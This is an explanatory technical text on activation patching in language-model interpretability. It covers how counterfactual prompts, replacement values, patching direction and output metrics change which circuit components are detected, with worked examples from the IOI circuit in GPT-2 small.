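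When they altered only the second mention of the subject, four of the six techniques detected the name mover 9.9, and none detected the other two name movers, 9.6 and 10.0. All six detected the induction head 5.5 and two or three of the four S-inhibition heads. When they instead altered the first mention and the indirect object, five of the six detected all three name movers, and the sixth, name replacement scored by probability, detected only 9.9. None of the six detected any S-inhibition heads.

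Zhang and Nanda suggest that altering different tokens traces different information, and the known circuit helps explain how. Replacing the first "John" and "Mary" gives a prompt such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to". "Mary" no longer appears, so a patch can raise its logit only by bringing in the name from the clean run. Patching in a name mover's clean output does this. An S-inhibition head carries a signal about which name to avoid, and restoring that signal would at best steer the name movers towards "Bob".

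Swapping the names' roles leaves "Mary" in the prompt, so an S-inhibition head can help restore the answer by redirecting several name movers at once. The name movers' outputs also change, so patching them should have some effect. These heads may have been missed partly because the detection threshold depends on the spread of effects across all heads, and a few heads with very large effects raise it for the rest.

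Neither choice of tokens is better overall. With name replacement and the logit difference, changing the second mention detects seven of the circuit's 26 heads, and changing the other two names detects five. Three heads appear in both sets, so the two experiments together detect nine.

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) reports a similar dependence for the induction heads. With ABC prompts, head 5.5 ranks second. When a similar name replaces the original and the sentence remains a valid IOI prompt, 5.5 and the other three induction heads rank outside the top 26 on the same measure. The paper attributes this to interaction, with nearly all of these heads' contribution depending on what the rest of the model is doing. However, Zhang and Nanda detected 5.5 after this kind of replacement, so the details of the measurement probably matter too.

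### Narrow changes for exploring, broad changes for confirming

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow changes for finding components and broad ones for checking a finished circuit. They explain the first recommendation with a hypothetical circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer raises the logit of "Prize" when it receives both words.

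If the counterfactual replaces both words at random, noising shows that the head, the neuron and both word embeddings are necessary, but not which word each one depends on. Changing only "Nobel" alters the head's output but not the embedding of "Peace", while changing only "Peace" alters that embedding but not the head's output. Using prompt pairs that differ in only one word can therefore separate these dependencies. Such pairs also make denoising more sensitive. Restoring the head is enough to bring back "Prize" when only "Nobel" has changed, but not when both words have changed, because "Peace" is still missing.

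A narrow change to the prompt can leave much of the original information in place. *Induction Meets Biology* (Pomerants, Nikankin et al., 2026) studied models that predict a hidden amino acid in a protein by finding another copy of the same segment. The counterfactual replaced every amino acid in the intact copy with its highest-scoring evolutionary substitute. This removes the exact answer but keeps the copy's length and much of its biochemistry. A neuron that responds to a group of similar amino acids should therefore change relatively little, so the experiment may understate its importance, though some of these neurons still ranked among the most important.

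To confirm a proposed circuit, the researcher replaces all activations outside it with those from the counterfactual prompt and checks that the behaviour survives. If the counterfactual prompt keeps some variable fixed, the replaced components still supply its correct value, so an incomplete circuit can pass the test.

Suppose someone proposes an IOI circuit that omits the duplicate-token and induction heads, and tests it with the counterfactual "Alice, Bob, Alice". The omitted heads still signal that the repeated name came first, which is also true of the clean prompt, so the test would barely detect their absence. When Wang and colleagues patched these heads from sentences with different names in the same positions, the logit difference fell by less than 8% of the drop caused by patching the S-inhibition heads. When the counterfactual changed the positions, it fell by at least 88% of that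 drop. Three unrelated names would reveal the omission because no name repeats and the heads have no correct position to pass on.

Even a change that breaks the behaviour can be too narrow to confirm a circuit. *MIB* evaluates circuits with its version of ABC, which replaces only the third name. The previous-token heads then have identical activations in the first sentence of both prompts, so omitting them from a circuit would change nothing there.

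*MIB* gives eight counterfactuals for its example IOI sentence, and which to use depends on the question. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which reports on a competition built on this benchmark, describes two uses. To evaluate a circuit, researchers choose counterfactuals that push the model towards the opposite answer, and check that changing components outside the circuit has little effect. To find where a model stores a particular variable, they choose counterfactuals that change that variable precisely.

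### Causes that counterfactual tests miss

Patching can miss some causes even when the counterfactual changes the right variable. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) attributes this to the theory of causation behind patching, in which an effect depends on a cause if the effect would not have happened without the cause. In a standard philosophical example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it. The bottle would have shattered without Suzy's rock and also without Billy's, so by this test neither rock was a cause.

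The same thing can happen in a network. Let two neurons each add 1 to the input of a third, whose output can't go above 1. Noising either neuron alone leaves the output at 1, so both get an effect of zero. Noising both brings the output down to 0.

More varied prompts can help when the two causes are not true duplicates. Mueller imagines one component that detects geographical terms and another that detects political terms, both of which help the model predict the name of a country. Either component might be enough when a question contains both kinds of term. Questions with only one kind would show what each component contributes.

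Patching one component at a time can find the main cause but miss its backups. For example, the backup name movers in the IOI circuit appear only after the researcher has disabled the main cause.

It isn't clear how much simultaneous redundancy matters in practice. Mueller concedes that, as of 2024, nobody had demonstrated it in a large language model, although backups were well documented. When several components favor the same answer, their effects usually add up, so each one's effect can be measured. He still argues that a faster search doesn't justify missing a few components. If models store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, the misses will be concentrated there and bias the picture of what the model does.

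The other problem Mueller describes is that an outcome may not depend on the first event in a causal chain, even when each step depends on the one before it. For example, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The ducking depends on the boulder and the survival depends on the ducking, but the hiker would also have survived if the boulder had never moved. Likewise, an early component in a model can affect a later one that matters to the answer, yet have little effect on the answer itself.

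Mueller tried this on Pythia 70M, a small model, as it continued numbered lists. An earlier study had found a circuit containing a layer-3 feature (an interpretable unit that a separate network extracts from the activations) that promotes the next item in a sequence, but the circuit did not show how that feature arose. Mueller repeated the search using the feature's activation as the metric instead of the difference between two output logits. The new circuit contained a chain from detectors of single numbers, through detectors of number sequences, to detectors of increasing sequences. Mueller calls the case an anecdote, and he labelled the features by hand, but it suggests that finding some missing components requires a different metric, not just a different prompt.

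### Choosing a set of counterfactuals

A single pair can't cover a hypothesis with several variables, so the choice of counterfactuals should start from the hypothesis.

1. List the variables that the supposed mechanism uses. For IOI, these are the indirect object's name, the subject's name, their order, and whether a name repeats. Add anything the mechanism takes for granted, such as the fact that a name comes next.
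2. Write one counterfactual for each variable, changing nothing else if possible. "John, Alice, John" changes only the indirect object, "Alice, Mary, Alice" only the subject, and "Mary, John, John" only the order.
3. If a variable can't change alone, add a pair that changes its companion without it. "John, Mary, Alice" breaks the repetition but also introduces a new name. "Alice, Mary, Alice" introduces the same name and keeps a repetition, so a component that responds only to the first is more likely to track repetition.
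4. Before patching, write down which components should respond to each counterfactual and which should not. A response where the hypothesis predicts none counts against it.
5. Patch with each counterfactual separately and compare the effects for each component. Averaging them together would hide the pattern that identifies its role.
6. Build the circuit, then test it with a broad counterfactual that changes every variable on the list.

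*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) gives the number of runs for activation patching as proportional to $nk$, for $n$ data points and $k$ components. With $c$ counterfactuals for each clean prompt, this becomes $nck$. For 100 clean prompts, five counterfactuals each and the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, patching takes 72,000 patched runs, plus 600 unpatched ones. Patching each of 15 token positions separately would require 1.08 million patched runs.

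Attribution patching makes a large set of pairs practical. For each pair, it estimates the effect of every component at once, using two forward passes and one backward pass (about as much compute as two more forward passes). Nanda calculates that this takes about 30,000 times less compute than exact patching for every head and position of GPT-2 XL on a 100-token prompt. The gradient for estimating the effect of noising comes from the clean prompt, so all five counterfactuals can share it as long as the metric stays the same. The whole set then takes about as much compute as 800 forward passes.

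The estimates are reasonable for the outputs of single heads but poor for the whole residual stream, so Nanda recommends using them to find candidates, which exact patching can then check. Checking the 20 highest-ranked heads would take 10,000 runs.

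## What replaces the original activation, and in which direction

Researchers replace the original activation with one from a counterfactual prompt, or with zeros, averages, random noise or trained constants. These remove different information, so the effect of patching a component can depend on which replacement is used. It can also depend on the direction of patching, since some components have a large effect under noising and none under denoising, or the reverse.

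### Six replacement values

Suppose that a hypothetical attention head outputs two numbers at the last token of an IOI prompt. One is always 5, and later layers use it to predict that a name comes next. The other is 1 if the answer is the first name in the sentence and −1 if it is the second. On a prompt where the head outputs (5, 1), in a dataset with equal numbers of both kinds, a researcher could replace that output with any of these:

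| Replacement | Where the value comes from | Example | What it removes | Does the model stay near its normal activations? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | A vector of zeros | (0, 0) | Everything, including what is the same on all prompts | Often not |
| Mean | The head's average over a dataset | (5, 0) | Whatever varies across the dataset | Usually closer than with zero, though this head never outputs (5, 0) itself |
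| Resampled | The head's output on a randomly drawn prompt | (5, 1) or (5, −1) | Whatever varies, with another prompt's information in its place | The value is normal but may clash with the rest of the run |
| Counterfactual | The head's output on the matched prompt | (5, −1) | Whatever differs between the two prompts | As with resampling, but with fewer clashes |
| Gaussian noise | The original plus random numbers | (5.8, −0.3), say | An amount that depends on the strength of the noise | Often not |
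| Optimal | A constant trained to do the least damage | about (5, 0) | Whatever varies across the dataset | Nothing guarantees it |

Many papers use "resample ablation" for both resampled and counterfactual values. Researchers usually add noise to the token embeddings rather than to the head, so the head computes its output from the noisy input.

When a mean or resampled value replaces an activation, the pool of prompts it comes from determines what is removed. If every prompt in the pool calls for a name, the replacement keeps whatever the activation contributes to predicting names in general. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) draws its values from the model's training text, most of which has nothing to do with the task, so its replacements would usually remove that general contribution too.

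Suppose the logit difference, first name minus second, is twice the head's second number, so it is 2 on this prompt. Replacing the head's output with zero or the mean changes the difference to 0, and using the counterfactual value changes it to −2. A resampled value leaves it at 2 half the time and changes it to −2 otherwise. The average effect is therefore −2 for zero, mean and resampled values, and −4 for the counterfactual value. Zero also removes the signal that a name comes next, but the logit difference doesn't measure that signal.

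### Lost information and false information

A replacement value can hurt the model's performance in two ways, which *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) calls deletion and spoofing. Deletion removes information that later layers need. Spoofing inserts false information, so the model treats the prompt as a different one or receives a combination of signals that never occurred in training.

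The imaginary head shows the difference if the two names are the only possible answers. With the mean value, the model gives each name a probability of 50%, and the KL divergence from its original output is 0.33. With resampled values, the KL divergence averages 0.76. Neither replacement depends on the prompt, so both remove all the head's information about the answer. The extra 0.43 comes from spoofing on the prompts where the resampled value points to the wrong name.

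Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found a real case in Pythia 2.8B, a model that can recall whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. When they replaced every activation with its mean, the model was right about a third of the time, as if it were guessing. When they used activations from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, it was right 0% of the time, because the replacement values carried a wrong answer. The circuit under test also scored 0% with these values. (The researchers who proposed it were only trying to find where the model recalls the fact, so the score doesn't refute them.)

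Li and Janson's optimal replacement is meant to keep spoofing to a minimum. For a component $e$, it uses the constant

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathcal{L}(f_e(x, a),\, f(x))\big]$$

where $f(x)$ is the model's normal output on prompt $x$, $f_e(x,a)$ is its output with the component set to $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far apart the two are. No other value that is independent of the prompt can give a lower average loss. The proof is short. A resampled value is a random choice among constants, so its expected loss is an average of the losses that those constants would give, and an average can't be lower than the minimum.

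No formula gives $a^*$ directly, so researchers start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent. *MIB* trains each constant for up to 1,000 steps and stops early if the loss on held-out prompts has not improved for 150 steps.

On IOI prompts in GPT-2 small, Li and Janson measured the loss from replacing each attention head and MLP layer in turn:

| Replacement | Loss under optimal replacement as a share of the loss under this one (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual replacement |
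|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resampled | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, replacing the activation with zero did about nine times as much damage as replacing it with the best constant. Li and Janson attribute all of the excess to spoofing, so they conclude that the older methods mostly measure something other than the loss of information. Replacing with zero also ranks the components quite differently from counterfactual replacement, so rescaling its scores would not fix the problem.

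The conclusion follows if we measure a component's importance by the best the model could do without the information the component carries about the prompt, but not if the question is whether the constant 5 matters, because the trained constant can keep the 5. An optimal value also can't show which variable a component tracks, because it doesn't change one variable while holding the others fixed, as a well-chosen counterfactual does. Gradient descent may also find a value far from anything the component produces. Using an optimal value does have the practical advantage of needing no matched prompts, which are hard to write for many behaviours.

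The choice of replacement value can greatly affect results for whole circuits. Li and Janson searched for IOI circuits made of edges, which are connections between two components, and replaced every edge outside the circuit. At 1,000 edges, the circuit found with optimal values had 32% lower loss than the one found with counterfactual values, 62% lower than with means and 88% lower than with resampled values. Some of this gain may come from training the optimal values, which are constants, together with the circuit. They could then make up for a missing component as well as avoid false signals.

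### Noise against token replacement

Zhang and Nanda compared two ways of corrupting the subject of a factual prompt. One was to add noise to it, as Meng and colleagues did in causal tracing, and the other was to replace it with another subject of the same token length. The noise had three times the standard deviation of the model's token embeddings. For the replacements, they assembled 145 pairs of prompts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "Kinkakuji Temple is in the city of", and used each prompt in a pair as the clean one in turn. GPT-2 XL scored 49.0% on these prompts, a figure the paper describes as accuracy in the main text and as the average probability of the right token in an appendix.

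In one experiment, researchers restored the outputs of five neighbouring MLP layers at a time, at the last token of the subject. The effect peaked clearly around layer 16 when they had corrupted the prompt with noise, but the peak was hardly visible when they had replaced tokens instead. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times higher with noise than with token replacement. A researcher who used only noise would therefore see much stronger evidence that the model recalls facts in its middle layers.

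Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model's mechanisms as well as removing information, and they looked for signs of this in the IOI circuit. On clean prompts, the name movers gave the indirect object an average of 0.58 of their attention. When the researchers replaced the second "John" with "Mary", the heads behaved the same way with the names' roles reversed. When the researchers instead added noise to the second "John", the heads gave 0.26 to the indirect object and 0.21 to the subject.

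A working circuit might also split its attention evenly if it had no information about which name repeats, so an even split alone does not show a malfunction. A better test is to restore that information and see whether the circuit recovers. After token replacement, restoring the S-inhibition heads brought the logit difference to 1.04, where 1 is full recovery. After noise, restoring the same heads brought it to only 0.49, and the name movers' attention did not return to normal.

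Noise also made head 0.10 appear to work against the answer, although this head marks the repeated name and so should support the answer. The head is in the first layer and receives the noisy embeddings directly, and its usual attention pattern largely disappeared.

Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative and do not claim that results from noise are illusory. They tested only denoising, in models of up to 6 billion parameters. Noise also doesn't always exaggerate peaks. When they patched single MLP layers in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on arithmetic problems, token replacement gave peaks up to four times sharper than noise did for addition and subtraction. The two methods nearly matched for multiplication.

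They also tried the greater-than task, in which GPT-2 small has to complete "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17" with a number above 45. The overlap between the heads found with noise and with token replacement depends on the metric, though they describe the two sets as mostly disjoint. With the logit difference, each method found five heads that support the answer, three of which were the same, but noise also flagged three heads as harmful that token replacement did not.

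In another comparison, noise spread the measured effect more evenly across layers than a trained constant did. Li and Janson repeated causal tracing in GPT-2 XL, replacing the subject with the constant instead of adding noise to it. Restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last token then recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, while the highest figure for any five-layer window with noise was 20.2%. For windows centred on layers 15 to 23, the average was 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise, which suggests that noise attributes some of the recovery to layers that contribute little. The 42.6% is partly a product of the method, because they trained each constant to make restoring a specific window succeed. The same training makes the low scores elsewhere more convincing, since those layers recovered little even with a constant trained to help them.

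### The strength of the noise

Unlike replacing tokens, adding noise requires choosing how strong the noise should be. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that with slightly weaker noise than Meng and colleagues used, a model can still complete the prompt correctly, so there is no lost answer to restore.

Méloux and colleagues tested nine noise amplitudes, from 0.01 to 5, in GPT-2 small. At each amplitude, they drew fresh noise repeatedly and used an automatic method to find a circuit for each draw. They compared pairs of circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in either. For example, two ten-edge circuits that share five edges score 5/15, or 0.33. The relative variability of the index was greatest at an amplitude of about 0.2, where some pairs of circuits agreed much better than others even though only the random noise had changed.

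Méloux and colleagues conclude that changing the noise strength changes the experimental question, and advise researchers to report results over a range of strengths. But they found their circuits using gradient-based estimates, which become less reliable as the change in activation grows. If a circuit changes under stronger noise, the cause may be a worse estimate rather than a different mechanism.

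They also compared mean and counterfactual values directly on the greater-than task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, with the other settings fixed. The circuit had 28 edges with means and 16 with counterfactual values. The overlap was 0.571, or 16/28, so all 16 edges must be among the 28. The two circuits' outputs differed from the full model's on 19% and 20% of prompts. Computing a separate mean for each token position had a much larger effect. The resulting circuit had 33 edges, only 14 of which were among the 28 found with means, and its output differed from the full model's on 41% of prompts.

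### One circuit, many faithfulness scores

To test their IOI circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced everything outside it and checked how much of the logit difference survived:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\text{logit difference of the circuit}}{\text{logit difference of the full model}} \times 100\%$$

*Interpretability in the Wild* reported that its circuit reproduced 87% of the full model's logit difference between the right and wrong names. Miller and colleagues tested the same circuit in other ways. Depending on their choices, the score rose above 100%, meaning that the circuit favoured the right name by a larger margin than the full model did, or fell below 0%, meaning that the circuit gave the wrong name the higher logit.

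Wang and colleagues replaced activations with their means over ABC prompts, which contain three unrelated names. Using activations from individual ABC prompts instead gave lower scores, though the difference was statistically significant only when Miller and colleagues replaced whole components rather than edges. The original test averaged over about seven prompts for each sentence template, and the score rose steadily as Miller and colleagues added more.

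They also switched from replacing components to replacing edges, the connections between components. Replacing a component changes what every later part of the model receives from it, while replacing an edge changes only what one receiver gets. Clean information can then travel only along the edges in the circuit. This is a stricter test of which edges matter, yet it gave substantially higher scores. Some edges outside the circuit may normally work against the right answer, in which case cutting them would help.

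The remaining choice was whether to take token positions into account. The IOI circuit specifies the positions where each head acts, so the S-inhibition heads, for instance, belong to it only at the last token. Ignoring these positions consistently lowered the score.

Wang and colleagues defined the circuit by specific edges and positions, so a test should use both. But the median score for that version of the test was well over 100%, which Miller and colleagues find worrying. If Wang and colleagues had seen such a score, or a negative one, they might have trusted the circuit less or added different edges to it. Their definition doesn't specify whether the replacement values should be means or single activations.

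### A model with a known circuit

Nobody knows the true circuit in a trained model, so a disagreement between two tests is hard to resolve. Miller and colleagues therefore used X-Proportion, a tiny transformer whose weights come from compiling a short program rather than from training. At each position, it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". For the input y, x, z, x, w, the correct output is 0, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5, 0.4.

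The model uses only one MLP layer, MLP 0, and one attention head, Attn 1.0. The disputed edge runs from the input directly to the head. This edge carries both the characters and their positions, but the head uses only the positions, which it needs to average over the right characters.

1. Replace the edge's activation with its value on z, w, w, y, x. The characters change, but the head doesn't use them from this edge. The positions are still 1 to 5. The output stays the same, so the edge has no effect and doesn't belong to the circuit.
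2. Replace the activation with zeros. The positions disappear, and the head can no longer tell which characters come before which. If it averaged over all five, for example, it would output 0.4 everywhere. The output is now wrong, so the edge does belong to the circuit.

An earlier study had used the circuit with this edge as the correct answer when grading three automatic methods for finding circuits. All three methods rely on counterfactual values, or on estimates of their effect, and none recovered the circuit fully. When Miller and colleagues graded the methods against the circuit without the edge, and adapted two of them to work on edges, all three scored perfectly. The methods had fallen short earlier partly because the reference circuit was based on a different replacement value from the one they used.

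The example also helps explain why using a mean for each position can give a different circuit from using a single overall mean. In X-Proportion, a separate mean for each position would preserve the positional information that an average over all positions would destroy.

### Noising and denoising a logic gate

Patching the same pair of prompts in opposite directions can give different results. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with three components, where C computes its output from A and B. A and B are both 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the counterfactual. The table also includes a third case, in which C is the sum of A and B.

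| How C works | Clean run | After noising A | Counterfactual run | After denoising A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A AND B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A OR B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A + B | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Noising finds A in the AND gate, because breaking either input is enough to break the output. Denoising misses it, because B is still 0. The OR gate is Mueller's case of two redundant causes, which noising one at a time misses, but denoising A is enough to restore the output. B behaves like A throughout, and patching C itself works in both directions. (Heimersheim and Nanda's description of noising in the OR gate twice says "denoising" where the reasoning requires noising.)

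One equation covers all three cases:

$$C = \alpha A + \beta B + \gamma AB$$

Noising A lowers C by $\alpha + \gamma$, and denoising A raises it by $\alpha$. The difference, $\gamma$, is the interaction between A and B. It is 1 for AND, −1 for OR and 0 for a sum. We therefore need to compare both directions to tell whether a component's contribution depends on other components that also differ between the prompts.

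*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) extends the argument to whole circuits built from these three types. Noising and denoising both recover all the inputs of sums, but only noising recovers all the inputs of AND gates, and only denoising recovers all the inputs of OR gates. A circuit found using only one direction may therefore be incomplete in a predictable way.

Denoising tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and noising tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. It is risky to read "sufficient" too strongly. In the AND gate, restoring C brings the behaviour back completely, but the clean value of C was computed from A and B, so the result doesn't mean that C could have produced the answer without them.

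### Backup heads

The name movers and their backups in the IOI circuit act somewhat like an OR gate. The backups compensate when the name movers are noised, so noising understates what the name movers do in the intact model. Heimersheim and Nanda cite compensation of about 70% in another model. At that rate, removing a component that adds 1 to the score would lower it by only 0.3.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* measures how much later components compensate for a removed head by comparing the head's direct contribution to the correct token's logit with the drop in that logit after removal. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, later components have made up the other 0.3.

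The backup heads are even easier to miss. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) scored each head of GPT-2 small by the effect of removing it alone, then measured how well the scores separated the eight known backups from the other heads. The separation was 0.60, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.94 when the paper instead scored each head by how much its effect grew after the three name movers were removed.

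Denoising, which works for a plain OR gate, may not find the backups either. Both inputs to a plain OR gate are on in the clean run, but a backup head is mostly off because the name movers are working, so patching in its clean activation restores little. Zhang and Nanda's denoising experiment on the first two names detected no backups, which fits this explanation.

The compensation also has more than one source. *Copy Suppression* (2023) found that backup heads pay less attention to a name when the name movers are already predicting it, and raise its logit when they do attend to it. Negative name movers instead push down a name that earlier heads have predicted. Removing the name movers leaves them with less to suppress, so the score falls by less than it otherwise would, even though no backup component has switched on. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) goes further, arguing that the opposition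 is already present in the undamaged model. All seven IOI heads that fit its account counteract the name movers. If that is right, the OR gate is useful for predicting what noising will miss, but it doesn't accurately describe how some of these heads work.

### Choosing a replacement value

Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing tokens, and adding noise only when no suitable token of the right length exists. They prefer replacement mainly because a counterfactual prompt is an ordinary input, so it produces ordinary activations.

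Even with an ordinary replacement value, a patched run may be abnormal, because it combines activations from two prompts and that combination may never occur naturally. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention push activations away from their natural distribution. In synthetic examples, these shifts activated pathways that the model does not normally use, yet the output still seemed to confirm the researcher's hypothesis. Some shifts are harmless because later layers ignore them. But *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that in a real network nobody knows which interventions succeed for the right reason, so there is no ground truth for telling harmful shifts from harmless ones.

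Miller and colleagues argue that no single replacement value is correct, because the choice partly defines the task. They suggest replacing activations with zeros if the researcher wants the IOI circuit to include the mechanism that decides to output a name, and with means if the researcher takes that decision for granted.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Zhang and Nanda are concerned with whether the model still works normally during the test, and Miller and colleagues with what the test requires the model to do. Replacing an activation with zeros removes the signal that a name comes next, but it also removes everything else and may cause damage unrelated to names. A counterfactual prompt that calls for another kind of word, like the earlier one about spilled milk, changes that signal with much less disruption. Token replacement can therefore answer many of the questions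 for which Miller and colleagues would use zeros, provided the metric registers the change.

Replacing an activation with one from another prompt can't reveal every edge a model uses. In the X-Proportion task, every five-character input has the same five positions, so changing the characters won't reveal the edge that carries positional information. A researcher who counts the handling of positions as part of the task has to use zeros or another value that destroys this information, which risks pushing a trained model into states it never normally reaches.

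## Metrics for a one-token answer

The metric determines which changes in the output count. In a task such as IOI, where the answer is a single token, the usual metrics are all computed from the same logits. Even so, the same patch can show a large effect, no effect or an effect with the opposite sign, depending on the metric.

### The formulas

Let $z_t$ be the logit of token $t$, $r$ the right answer and $r'$ a chosen wrong answer. The subscripts cl, * and pt stand for the clean, counterfactual and patched runs.

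| Metric | Formula | Responds to | Ignores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference (LD) | $z_r - z_{r'}$ | The gap between the two answers | Anything that moves both equally; all other tokens |
| Normalised logit difference | $\dfrac{LD_{pt} - LD_{*}}{LD_{cl} - LD_{*}}$ | The share of the gap between the two unpatched runs that the patch restores | The same as logit difference |
| Probability | $P(r) = e^{z_r} / \sum_t e^{z_t}$ | The right answer against all other tokens, most strongly near 50% | Most changes near 0 or 1; which wrong answer gains or loses |
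| Log-probability | $z_r - \log \sum_t e^{z_t}$ | The same contest, in proportional terms | Further gains once the answer is nearly certain |
| KL divergence | $\sum_t P_{cl}(t) \log \dfrac{P_{cl}(t)}{P(t)}$ | Any departure from the clean run's output | Whether the departure helps or hurts the answer |
| Accuracy | 1 if $z_r$ is the largest logit, otherwise 0 | The answer entering or leaving first place | All other changes |

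For KL divergence, Zhang and Nanda subtract the patched value from the unpatched one, so a positive effect means the patch brought the output closer to the clean run.

The logit difference equals the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities, because the softmax denominator is the same for both and cancels. A logit difference of 3 therefore means the right answer is $e^3$, or about 20, times as probable as the wrong one, whatever the other tokens' logits are.

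### Four patches on one run

Suppose that a counterfactual run ends with a logit of 0 for "Mary" and 3 for "John", and that all other tokens together weigh as much as one token with a logit of 2. Then

$$P(\text{Mary}) = \frac{e^0}{e^0 + e^3 + e^2} = \frac{1}{1 + 20.1 + 7.4} \approx 0.035$$

Let the clean run be the mirror image, with 3 for "Mary", 0 for "John" and 2 for the rest. The logit difference is then −3 in the counterfactual run and 3 in the clean run. Four denoising patches have these effects:

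| Patch | Logit difference | Normalised | P(Mary) | Log-probability | KL divergence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: adds 2 to "Mary" | +2 | +0.33 | +0.177 | +1.80 | +1.21 | 0 |
| B: adds 2 to both names | 0 | 0 | +0.010 | +0.25 | −0.26 | 0 |
| C: lowers "John" by 2 | +2 | +0.33 | +0.055 | +0.94 | +0.87 | 0 |
| D: lowers "Mary" by 2 | −2 | −0.33 | −0.030 | −1.97 | −1.38 | 0 |

### Shared effects and damage to the wrong answer

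Patch B acts like the earlier imaginary head that raises every name, and again the logit difference doesn't change. Probability is an inconsistent measure of this kind of head because the result depends on which name starts ahead. Here "John" starts with far more probability and takes most of the gain, so "Mary" rises by only 0.010. In the earlier example, where "Mary" was ahead, the same kind of contribution made a large difference. The KL effect of B is negative because the patch raises "John" from 71% to 91%, further from its clean-run probability of under 4%.

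Logit difference gives patch C the same score as patch A, although C does not promote "Mary". Heimersheim and Nanda warn that this metric can produce false positives. In a counterfactual run, the wrong answer usually has a high probability, so a patch that merely damages the model is likely to lower it. In the extreme case, a patch could make all of GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens equally likely. The logit difference would rise from −3 to 0, which counts as recovering half of the behaviour, while the probability of "Mary" would fall from 0.035 to 0.00002.

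Heimersheim and Nanda accordingly list probability and log-probability as free of this false positive. That is right when the damage is general, but C lowers only the logit of "John", so "Mary" gains part of the probability that "John" loses. Measured by log-probability, C has about half the effect of A.

Looking at each answer separately solves this problem. The logit of "Mary" rises by 2 under A and stays the same under C. A single logit has no fixed zero, so it needs a baseline, such as the average logit over the vocabulary.

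A patch like C isn't always a false positive. Restoring an S-inhibition head, for example, could well lower the logit for "John". The separate logits show which one changed, but not whether the patch changed it by restoring the mechanism or by damaging the model's computation.

### The floor under probability

A and D change the same logit by the same amount in opposite directions. A raises the probability of "Mary" by 0.177, but D lowers it by only 0.030, because the probability starts at 0.035 and can't go below zero. When the starting probability is near zero, a harmful component can barely lower it, even if it lowers the logit a lot.

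Because of this floor, Zhang and Nanda missed the negative name mover 11.10 when they replaced the second mention of the subject. In the counterfactual run, the original answer had an average probability of 0.03, so no head could score below −0.03. The mean effect over all heads was 0.003 and the standard deviation was 0.015. The threshold for detecting a harmful head was two standard deviations below the mean, or −0.027, which a head could reach only by suppressing the answer almost completely. Head 11.10 scored −0.022.

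The other two metrics detected the head in the same experiment. The results for both negative name movers, 10.7 and 11.10, under other changes to the prompt were:

| Change to the prompt | Logit difference | Probability | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second mention of the subject replaced | Both | 10.7 only | Both |
| Noise on the second mention | Both | Both | Both |
| First mention and indirect object replaced | Both | Neither | Neither |
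| Noise on the first mention and indirect object | Both | Neither | Neither |

Adding noise to the second mention left the right answer with a probability of 0.13, so harmful heads had more room to lower it. Replacing all three names with unrelated ones cut the probability of the original answer to 0.0005. The probability metric then detected neither harmful head, while logit difference still worked.

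The floor doesn't explain why KL divergence missed both heads in two of these experiments, because KL divergence has no upper limit and is large for D in the worked example. It may have missed them partly because the detection threshold rises with the spread of effects.

Log-probability has no floor either. It changes by −1.97 under D, slightly larger in magnitude than the +1.80 under A. A researcher who doesn't want to choose a wrong answer for comparison can avoid the floor by using log-probability instead of probability.

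Dividing the change in probability by its starting value doesn't solve the problem. A then scores about +5.0 and D −0.86, and no harmful patch can score below −1. In arithmetic experiments on GPT-J, Zhang and Nanda tried a metric from earlier work that averages two such ratios, one each for the right and wrong answers. With token replacement, the metric peaked extremely sharply at certain layers. They traced this to the right answer's tiny starting probability, which made small differences between layers look large.

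### Saturation and thresholds

A metric saturates when it stops rising even though the model's preference is still growing. Adding 2 to the logit of the right answer raises its probability from 0.2% to about 1.5%, from 27% to 73%, or from 99% to 99.9%, depending on where it started. The logit difference rises by 2 in all three cases, but log-probability rises by less than 0.01 in the last one.

Heimersheim and Nanda argue that logit difference is a more natural unit than probability because components add to the residual stream and, apart from the final normalisation, logit difference corresponds to a direction in that stream. A head that always subtracts 1 from the logit of a repeated name therefore adds 1 to the logit difference regardless of what other components do, while its effect on probability depends on how confident the model already was.

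Metrics can give different results on the same patching experiment, such as one in which GPT-2 medium completes "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of". The rank of the right answer jumps around layer 15, as the answer moves into second and then first place, but doesn't respond to any other change. Probability jumps around layer 17 and then flattens out, although the logit difference rises only modestly at that layer. Log-probability also flattens after layer 17, even though the model's confidence can still grow. A researcher looking for where the answer appears could therefore choose a different layer depending on the metric.

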